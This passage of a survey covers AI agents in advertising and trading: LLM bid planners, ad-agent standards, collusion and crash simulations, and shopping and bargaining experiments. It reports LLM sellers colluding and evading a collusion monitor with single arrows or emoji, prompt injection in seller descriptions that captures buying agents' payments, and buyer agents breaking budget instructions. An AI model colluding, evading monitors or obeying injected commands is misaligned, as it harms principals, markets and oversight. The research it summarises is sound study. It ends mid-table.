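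Overspending can also come from faults in the bidding software. According to the survey, a campaign can break its limits if one component controls the budget and another controls the return, and they run one after the other without sharing information. *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that current trained bidders sometimes raise their bids when the cost per sale is already far above the advertiser's limit, which a human bidder would hardly ever do. Several of these researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, although the paper does offer a solution to it.

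### Language models as planners

A language model is too slow to answer every bid request and too imprecise to rely on when a bid is close. But platforms commonly adjust the multipliers only every half hour or so, which leaves plenty of time to run one. Li and colleagues therefore split the work between two language models. LBM-Think reads a summary of recent spending and results and writes out whether bids should go up or down. LBM-Act, which is smaller, combines that recommendation with the current figures and sets the bidding parameters.

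The system, LBM, was tested on AuctionNet, a public benchmark from Alibaba with about five million advertising opportunities in each bidding period. LBM won 382 conversions (sales or similar results), against 364 for a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to bid from records of past campaigns. A language model that set the bids directly, without special training, won 289 and left about a quarter of the budget unspent.

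*AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University and Alibaba, separates the two jobs further. The planner, a larger language model, writes a strategy once before each bidding period, covering matters such as how much risk to take and how fast to spend. A small, fast network then sets the bids without further input from the planner until the next period. The researchers trained both parts in a simulated market against older kinds of bidder.

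The benchmark's main score counts conversions but deducts points when a campaign exceeds its cost limit.

| Method | Score on AuctionNet |
|---|---|
| Language model setting bids directly | 286 |
| Decision Transformer | 329 |
| Decision Transformer with a reward adjusted for cost | 343 |
| LBM | 348 |
| GAVE, the best method without a language model | 376 |
| AIGB-R1 | 385 |

The gains from language models are modest. Most of LBM's lead over the Decision Transformer disappears once the Decision Transformer has a better-designed reward, and GAVE beats LBM without using a language model. Making LBM's planner larger didn't help either. Before the final round of training, versions with 3 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters won 376, 375 and 374 conversions. Planning seems to matter most when the budget is small. AIGB-R1 scored about 2 per cent more than its best rival with the full budget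 and 13 per cent more with half the budget.

Much of AIGB-R1's improvement came from training in the simulator. Without a planner, that training raised the fast bidder's score from 343 to 367. Adding an off-the-shelf language model as planner brought it to 371, and training the two together brought it to 385.

LBM's average cost was 4 per cent below the limit, yet its score was 34 points lower than its conversions. Since the benchmark deducts points only for breaking the limit, some campaigns must have exceeded it. A platform could truthfully report that its bidder stays within customers' limits on average even when some customers' campaigns go over.

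The planners may still make bidding easier to supervise. When the researchers instructed LBM to lower its bids, it spent less of the budget and its costs fell, so a person could steer it in ordinary language. All these results come from the benchmark, so it is not known whether either system would earn more with real money. Li and colleagues avoided training on live auctions because they considered it too risky. According to auction theory, an advantage over older bidders may also shrink once rivals have the same software.

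### Two standards for advertising agents

A planner that only adjusts bids can work inside one platform, but an agent that finds ad space, negotiates a price and books a campaign has to communicate with many companies' systems. Two groups want to set the standards for this communication. Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab* describes the choice as between new standards made for AI agents and existing standards adapted for them.

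Yahoo, PubMatic, Scope3 and three other advertising technology companies founded the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025, with support from many more. It builds on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's method for connecting language models to outside tools, according to MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join*. Its supporters want buyers to be able to use whichever agent they like instead of learning each platform's menus. Digiday's *Inside the debate over agentic advertising and standards* also reports critics' worry that such protocols may only move power from one set of intermediaries to another. That worry is reasonable, since most of AdCP's founders are intermediaries.

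IAB Tech Lab is instead extending OpenRTB, the existing format for bid messages. IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced the plans in January and argued that several new standards would cause fragmentation. Its chief executive, Anthony Katsur, had already told The Current that the industry did not need another "trade group". Extending OpenRTB keeps existing features, such as limits on how often one person sees an advert, but developers have to understand OpenRTB first.

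The Agentic RTB Framework (ARTF), which IAB Tech Lab now calls the Agentic Real Time Framework, deals with the auction itself. A fraud-detection or pricing company packages its program in a sealed container, and the auction operator runs it in its own data centre, which avoids the delay of sending data across the internet. The program can propose changes to a bid message, but the operator decides whether to accept them, which is a sensible division of authority.

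AdCP's real competitor is IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), although AdCP is often compared with ARTF, which is only one part of AAMP. Many commentators have described AdCP and AAMP as complementary, with AdCP planning campaigns and AAMP handling the auction. *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Shailley Singh, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, rejects this and lists 13 functions that both cover, including finding ad space and negotiating prices. Singh is promoting AAMP, but Jochen Schlosser, chief technology and product officer at Adform, which has to pay to support both, also finds that they do largely the same job.

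Both sides have been adding controls. AAMP 2.3, which IAB Tech Lab (2026) released on 30 July, uses fixed rules for any step that commits money, so a language model can propose a deal but should not be able to invent the price. It also calls for human approval outside set spending thresholds. AdCP 3.0 also adds governance checks, according to StreamingMeme's *AdCP 3.0 Wants to Be HTTP for Agentic Ads*, a summary of the organisation's announcement.

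These controls have been tested on little real spending. IAB Tech Lab finalised ARTF 1.0 only in August 2026, and in September Schlosser said that very little money passed through either AdCP or AAMP. PubMatic, one of AdCP's founders, told AdExchanger about early tests in which agents handled only parts of a campaign, such as planning or troubleshooting. Schlosser expects platforms to translate between the standards, so that advertisers never notice which one they are using. He also doubts that advertisers want agents to take over, and says people want assistance instead.

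## Simulations of trading agents that collude or move together

In simulated markets, trading programs that pursue only their own profit learn to compete less, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. This is tacit collusion, in which prices or profits stay above the competitive level without any agreement. In another simulation, a few hundred agents built on language models turn one false news report into a crash. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice at the same time because they share models, data or instructions. Both failures can occur even when no agent is faulty. A firm could test its own agent for months without seeing either, because both appear only when several agents share a market.

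### How a program can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 a day, and if both charge a low price, each earns $6. A shop that undercuts the other earns $16 for one day. But if the other shop then lowers its price too, and both earn $6 a day for the next five days, the first shop earns $46 over the six days instead of $60. So both shops can keep the price high without communicating, as long as each expects the other to respond to undercutting with low prices.

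A program doesn't have to understand any of this to end up in the same place. Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple way of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round the program corrects one cell:

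new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case it turns out to be better. These random choices normally become rarer until they stop.

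If the situation includes the last round's prices, the table can hold one best action after a high price and another after a low one, which is enough to make punishment possible.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against one another. The programs reliably learned to collude, according to a summary in *Ex Machina* by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues. *Ex Machina* also lists later studies with related results in auctions and securities markets.

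### Two routes to collusion in trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether trading agents collude in a simulated securities market, where collusion should be harder than between two shops because traders can't see one another's orders. In each round, a few informed traders learn what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Information-insensitive investors ignore the latest news and buy when the price looks low by long-run standards. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price.

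Informed traders collude by trading less on what they know. As a simplified example, suppose two of them know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1.

| What the two traders do | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $108.00 | $16.00 each |
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | $106.00 | $18.00 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

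A trader that stops holding back while the other continues to do so gains $2.25 once. If the other trader then goes back to competing, each trader earns $2 less per round than if both had held back, so after two rounds the first trader has lost more than it gained.

The first route to collusion is punishment triggered by the price. Neither trader sees the other's order, but a price of $106 suggests that both kept their orders small, and $107.50 suggests that one of them didn't. The Q-learning programs reach this pattern in stages. At first they all trade at random, which makes large orders look very profitable. As the random choices become rarer, all the programs place large orders, prices move sharply, and the estimated profit from large orders falls towards the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that small orders earn more when the last price move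 was moderate. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the same situation recurs and the preference for small orders strengthens. After a sharp price move, large orders still have the highest estimated profit, so every program returns to them for a while, which acts as a punishment even though the programs have no concept of punishing.

Collusion by punishment depends on the price showing what the informed traders did. If noise traders routinely move the price by $5, a price of $107.50 doesn't show whether an informed trader deviated. Such collusion also needs many information-insensitive investors. When there are few, informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price no longer shows who deviated.

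The second route relies on a bias in how the programs learn and needs no punishment. Suppose noise traders happen to buy at the same moment as an informed program. The price jumps, and a large order loses more than a small one. The program lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. If the noise traders sell instead, the large order does unusually well. The program raises its estimate and places more large orders, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore affects the estimate for longer than good luck does, so the program trades too little. When all the informed programs learn this way, they all trade less and earn more.

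Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In the simulations, the second kind of collusion appeared across a wide range of markets that were too noisy for the first. In an earlier version of the work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji reported that the second kind persists even when prices are highly efficient. A regulator who made prices harder to read might therefore end the first kind and get the second. Both keep the price further from the asset's true value, which hurts investors who rely on prices and have no information of their own.

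### Objections to the collusion results

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and it could matter in court because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. But the researchers found profits above the competitive level, and other investors would lose the same amount whether or not this is called collusion.

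The amount of training is a more serious problem. Yang (2025), in slides on the paper, notes that it examines the programs' behaviour after learning has stabilised, in a trading game that repeats indefinitely. A real market may change long before then. Firms are also unlikely to let an untrained program place random orders with real money. They would probably train it first on past data or in a private simulator, where it would not trade against rivals' programs. The programs in the experiment learn together, so the results don't show whether programs trained separately would collude once they traded against each other.

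The simulated market also has a fixed group of informed traders. In a real market, a newcomer who noticed that an asset worth $112 was selling for $106 could buy it and push the price up. This objection is strongest for heavily traded shares in large companies and weaker for markets where only a few firms have the necessary information.

### Language-model sellers in an auction

People have written so much about cartels that a language model doesn't need to discover them by trial and error. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metal market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The researchers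 took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price.

The sellers had instructions to maximise profit. In most conditions they could send one another messages, though nothing suggested using the messages to fix prices.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| All sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
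| All sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers | $89.37 | $638 |
| Messages with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages with both | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, they coordinated more and their asking prices moved closer together. But they earned less in total, because they missed trades by holding out for a high price. The averages come from only ten sessions per condition, and the margins of error for the two trade prices overlap. The evidence that messages made sellers try to coordinate is therefore stronger than the evidence that the sellers succeeded.

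Coordination also varied by model. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to lower their prices to make a sale. Both models date from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

Pressure from management had the clearest effect, raising prices by almost $6. In a message, the chief executive warned that management was tracking each seller's average trade price and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Some of the increase may not be due to collusion, since a seller acting alone would also refuse low bids after reading such a message.

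In the oversight condition, another model read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers were told they could lose their licences, and after a top score they could send no more than five characters at a time. Some still tried to coordinate with a single arrow or emoji. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4 without pressure, but made almost no difference with it. A firm that monitors its agents' messages could inadvertently undo the benefit with one sentence about sales targets.

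The $90 benchmark is also weaker than it looks. With five identical sellers and five identical buyers, each trading one lot, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $96 could result from hard bargaining. The messages and the sellers' written reasoning are better evidence of collusion than the price alone.

Other experiments use clearer benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which language models kept prices 30 to 40 per cent above the competitive level, and small changes to the instructions altered the models' strategies.

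### Why a hundred agents can count as two

Trading agents that collude hold back from competing for as long as that is profitable, while agents that simply move together can cause damage within minutes, even if they gain nothing from it.

A large crowd of traders is normally safer than a small one because their mistakes cancel out. One buys too much, another sells too much, and the price hardly moves. How well this works depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Variance measures how widely mistakes spread around their average. If each agent's mistakes have a variance of σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average mistake of n agents is

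(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call the second term a floor. For m agents with unrelated mistakes, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent agents to which the n correlated ones amount:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

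A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent agents. At 0.1 they count as about nine, and at 0.01 as about fifty. Adding more agents soon stops helping because the effective number, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a million agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two.

To measure how correlated language models' trading decisions are, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's order that responded to the gap between price and fair value, then compared what was left. Averaging across more models would reduce the variance of this remainder only to about half that of a single model, so even a large number of such models would amount to roughly two independent ones. More capable models were more alike. After adjusting for capability, two models from the same company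 were not significantly more alike than two from different companies.

These estimates are rough. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so there is less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes much of the randomness that separate agents would show. The remaining correlation includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views, which every model saw. Still, a correlation even a fifth as large would make a very large crowd of agents equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

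### When agreement helps

The formula measures how much of their behaviour the agents share, but not whether that behaviour is wrong. Ross and colleagues therefore put language models into a simulated market for one asset, whose fair value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The other traders bought and sold at random. The language models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fair value.

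The price came closer to fair value as the share of traders that were language models rose. When all the traders were language models, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong. Doing better than random traders is not a demanding test, especially for agents with an estimate of fair value, but the result does show that agents can move together and improve a market.

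The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the true value rose to $120, the comments implied a value of at most $96, so agents sold when they should have bought. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of random traders. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, whereas every order had done so with neutral comments.

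The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Human traders might do no better if everything they read repeated the same falsehood. But a firm can easily connect thousands of agents to one news service, while people seldom all read the same eight comments.

### A run on a simulated fund

Agents can also all withdraw their money at the same time without any false information. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors in a fund who must decide whether to stay or take their money out. When many leave, the fund may fail, which hurts those who stay. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are weak enough, and everyone should stay if they are strong enough for the fund to survive whatever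 the investors do. In between, each investor should do what the others do, so both a full run and no run are possible.

When the investments carried a risk of default, the Q-learning investors all withdrew, even from a strong fund that they should have stayed in. The cause resembles the learning bias in the trading study. Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is worth 1.8 on average, but a program with a learning rate of 0.5 will cut its estimate from 1.8 to 0.9 after one default. Since 0.9 is less than 1, it then withdraws and gets none of the good results that would correct the estimate. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

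The learning bias made the programs in the trading study richer, but a similar bias made the investors in the fund poorer. Anand and colleagues report in the longer paper that removing the default risk brought the Q-learning investors back into line with theory, so their tendency to move together does not explain the problem on its own.

The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. They reasoned about average payoffs, so an occasional default didn't make them withdraw. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. This avoided the extreme outcomes but made the size of a withdrawal hard to predict.

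The language models agreed more when each was given its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's health. Without private readings, they had two equally good answers and no basis for choosing between them. With the readings, each model could follow a rule such as "leave if the reading is below a certain level", which works best when the others follow it too.

### How many agents it takes to crash a market

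*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how many correlated agents a market can withstand, which none of the experiments above did. It used three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received hundreds of descriptions of a market in which it held 300 shares. When a description included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. They nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

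The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that copied these answers. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is how long a well-known academic trading system takes to reason. Without agents, a false report moved the price by only 0.1 per cent. When agents copied DeepSeek's answers, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run, whichever model the agents copied.

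The speed of selling explains most of this. Other traders in the simulation bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price fell below $100. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by only about $2.50. With 400 agents, the report reached about 373, who sold 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. By the same arithmetic, that would lower the price by almost $6. The actual fall averaged 9.6 per cent because the simulated price also became more sensitive to each order as trading grew more volatile.

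Spreading out the orders raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. When each agent split its sale into four parts, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, though 400 still did every time. When agents worked on different schedules of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 did in 97 per cent. Real agents don't share a clock, so the higher threshold is probably more realistic.

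The threshold also rises with market depth, meaning how much buying and selling a market can absorb. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. That is about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison only indicates scale, because those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and respond in the same way to cause a similar crash.

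DeepSeek's agents could also cause a crash without false news. When a large seller pushed the price down by 2.6 per cent, 300 of them also sold, turning the fall into a crash in 94 per cent of runs. Luna's agents had no effect, because Luna didn't react to prices alone.

The simulation mostly used stored answers in place of live models, but a check with about 10,000 live calls to Luna produced crashes just as often. A bigger weakness is that no participant in the simulated market adapts. A real trading firm might see a sudden price drop with no confirmed news as a bargain and bring more money into the market.

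### Which controls prevented the crashes

Wang and Saxena repeated the runs with several controls. The table shows the average price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the runs in the last column, the price fell by 9.2 per cent even without the agents, about as far as in the 2010 Flash Crash.

| Control | False report | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
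| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's pause follows the rule for large shares in the United States. The price may not move more than 5 per cent from its average over the past five minutes, and trading stops if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. With 200 or 400 agents, the false report never triggered a pause in 300 runs across the three models. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, which made the rule less effective than it would be against a sudden fall.

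The automatic freeze is a fixed rule on the agents' side that blocks their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within a minute, without waiting for a language model to respond. It worked against all three shocks, but it also interrupted normal trading. In an hour with no shock, it stopped DeepSeek's agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini's 2.4 times. Every agent in the test had the same freeze. If only one broker adopted it, the freeze would protect that broker's customers from selling at the bottom but could not stop everyone else's agents from selling.

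Loss limits have to stop an agent without selling its shares. When agents instead sold automatically after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each group's sales pushed the next group past its limit. An owner might reasonably choose that rule to protect one account, but it was the most destructive rule in the study when hundreds of accounts used it.

### Why the simulations reach different results

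The same kind of model steadies one simulated market and crashes another largely because researchers give it different information. The agents that brought prices closer to fair value had an estimate of that value. The agents in the crash study saw only recent prices, their own position and perhaps a report, so they had no basis for judging that a share at $92 was cheap. The fund's language-model investors could reason from the rules of the game, which may be why their behavior stayed stable. A firm can give its own agents an independent estimate of value, though a model may easily abandon that estimate, as the false comments showed.

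Market depth also works differently in the two trading simulations. Ross and colleagues divide the agents' combined order by the number of agents before it moves the price. Doubling the number of agents therefore doesn't double their effect, and the simulation can't be used to find the point at which a crowd becomes too large. In the crash study, every extra share sold pushes the price further down. This is closer to what happens when many new customers begin trading an existing share, while dividing by the number of agents is more reasonable if the market grows along with them.

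How the agents learn also affects their decisions. A Q-learning program learns from past results, so a run of defaults can leave it too cautious even after conditions improve. A language model applies patterns from its training to a situation that the training didn't cover. More practice in realistic markets might correct the Q-learning program's excess caution, but it could also lead the programs to collude.

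Using several companies' models helps only if those models make different mistakes. In the crash study, a mixture of all three models did no better than DeepSeek alone after the false report, because all three tended to sell. In the outside crash, the same mixture reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent, because the third of the agents that ran on Luna ignored the falling price. The number of suppliers was the same in both cases, so a supervisor could not have predicted the difference by counting them.

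## Laboratory experiments with language models that trade, shop and bargain

Language models that shop for people tend to accept the first offer, and different models get very different prices when they bargain over the same goods. Both results come from laboratory experiments with no real money at stake. Researchers give a model a task, such as ordering a meal or selling a car, and compare its result with the best available outcome. The simulations of trading agents mostly measured damage to a market. Experiments on shopping and bargaining also measure losses to the person or business the model acts for, who can overpay on every order even when the market runs smoothly.

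### Why the first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace, built by Microsoft researchers, in which one agent acts for each customer and another for each business. In the experiments, a typical customer wants a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer values the purchase at twice the average price if the restaurant meets every requirement, and at nothing if it misses one.

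GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search returned only the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a rule that always bought the cheapest matching dish without checking for seating or music, so asking the businesses questions clearly helped.

Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may be unfairly poor. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them, but the extra enquiries didn't lead to better choices.

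Part of the explanation is probably that every model favoured the first offer it received. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but the model still accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but it was 4.5-fold in their weakest case.

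Accepting the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the later ones are no better. But when a search returns many poor matches, the first reply is more likely to come from one of them. This is how the researchers explain the harm from longer lists. Unlike the businesses in the experiment, real ones could adapt to the agents' habits, and they might then gain more by replying a second sooner than by lowering their prices.

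The problem may have more to do with when offers arrive than with the order in which they are listed. In a separate test, the search listed three identical businesses, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. However, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third business 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors. A marketplace could therefore hold all offers until a deadline and show them together. The delay would matter little in procurement, where a buyer can usually wait an hour. The idea still needs testing, because a model might favour the offer at the top of the page.

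### Sellers that manipulate buying agents

A dishonest business can also put false claims in its own description. Bansal and colleagues tested claims that might mislead people as well as agents, such as invented awards and reviews, and scares about competitors. They also tested prompt injection, in which the description contains commands to the agent.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually sent the dishonest business less than a third of the payments it could have received. The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini, the strongest prompt injection won the dishonest restaurant just over half of the possible payments. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often captured every payment. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

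These rates probably understate the risk from a determined seller. The researchers wrote each false description in advance, whereas a real seller could try hundreds of versions and keep whichever brought in the most orders. However, a real marketplace can expel a seller for lying, which the experiment left out.

An agent that resists lies can still have other weaknesses. A seller could often have won Sonnet 4.5's business without lying, by replying first.

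### When one side has the better negotiator

Agents that haggle over a price can lose money even when no one deceives them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. The buyer's and seller's agents both had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its principal's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and the researchers used GPT-4o to determine whether they had reached a deal.

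The researchers measured the cost of a weak negotiator by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal no matter which models took part.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
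| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, who lost little. The last column understates the seller's loss because it shows revenue, not profit. If a dealer pays $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14 per cent but profit falls by 70 per cent, from $20 to $6. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties dominate the last column. The discounts count each product equally, so they are a better guide for a firm that buys laptops.

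The seller's model also mattered more in the wider experiment. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This suggests that a firm with only one good model should use it for selling rather than buying.

OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average as a seller. GPT-4.1 was more willing to settle and made the highest total profit in the experiment, 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

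*The Illusion of Rationality* by Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models, newer on average, and found that general ability was a poor guide to bargaining ability. In its main game, an item cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general tests. A firm choosing a model to negotiate for it would need to test the model in the role it will play.

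Opening offers seem to matter in bargaining as well. Ríos and colleagues had models bargain with copies of themselves, and the final price tracked the seller's first proposal, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1 would be a perfect correlation). Many first proposals were exactly 50, whatever the item had cost the seller. This doesn't prove that the opening price determined the final one, since both could reflect the same underlying values. Assigning opening prices at random would test this better.

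Sellers also got the larger share when the gap between the two sides' values was small, and buyers did when it was large. The gap at which the advantage switched varied by model, and was about 50 units for Claude and 65 for Gemini. A counterparty that knew which model it was facing could probably exploit such patterns.

### Agents that exceed the budget

A buyer can tolerate a mediocre price more easily than a purchase it can't afford. In their experiment, Zhu and colleagues told every buyer's agent to reject any deal above the buyer's budget, but Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. Better negotiators such as o3 (2.7 per cent) and GPT-4.1 (2.2 per cent) went over less often. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 0.4 per cent, although it was a much weaker negotiator than o3.

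At GPT-4.1's rate, an agent that conducted 1,000 such negotiations a month, with budgets as tight as those in the experiment, would exceed its budget in about 22 of them. No model exceeded its budget when that budget was at least the retail price. The lowest of the five budgets was 20 per cent below the seller's cost, so the only correct outcome at that level was no deal. Sellers' agents accepted prices below cost in 0.3 to 7.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

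A payment system that refuses any charge above the cap would stop the overspending, but an agent could still waste money under the cap. When the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, some of the buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often began when the seller's agent asked for the budget. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price towards that figure. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way.

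Agents with more money also bargained less hard. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts. Some of that difference is automatic, because a buyer with less than the retail price can only accept a discounted deal. Still, it suggests giving the agent a target price and keeping the true limit in the payment system, so that the agent has no larger figure to reveal or aim for.

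Some agents had the opposite problem and bargained for too long. Weaker buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its final price. The principal would pay for the computing time and get nothing.

### An auction that people handle better

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that a small group of traders can find the competitive price even though each person knows only what the item is worth to them. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated his experiment with language models in a double auction, the same format as in the simulated metal market.

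Each market had 11 buyers, whose highest acceptable prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and 11 sellers, whose lowest acceptable prices covered the same range. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades a round. The researchers ran ten five-round markets for each model. The price spread in the table is the typical distance of trades from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, so 3.5 per cent means 7 cents.

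| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
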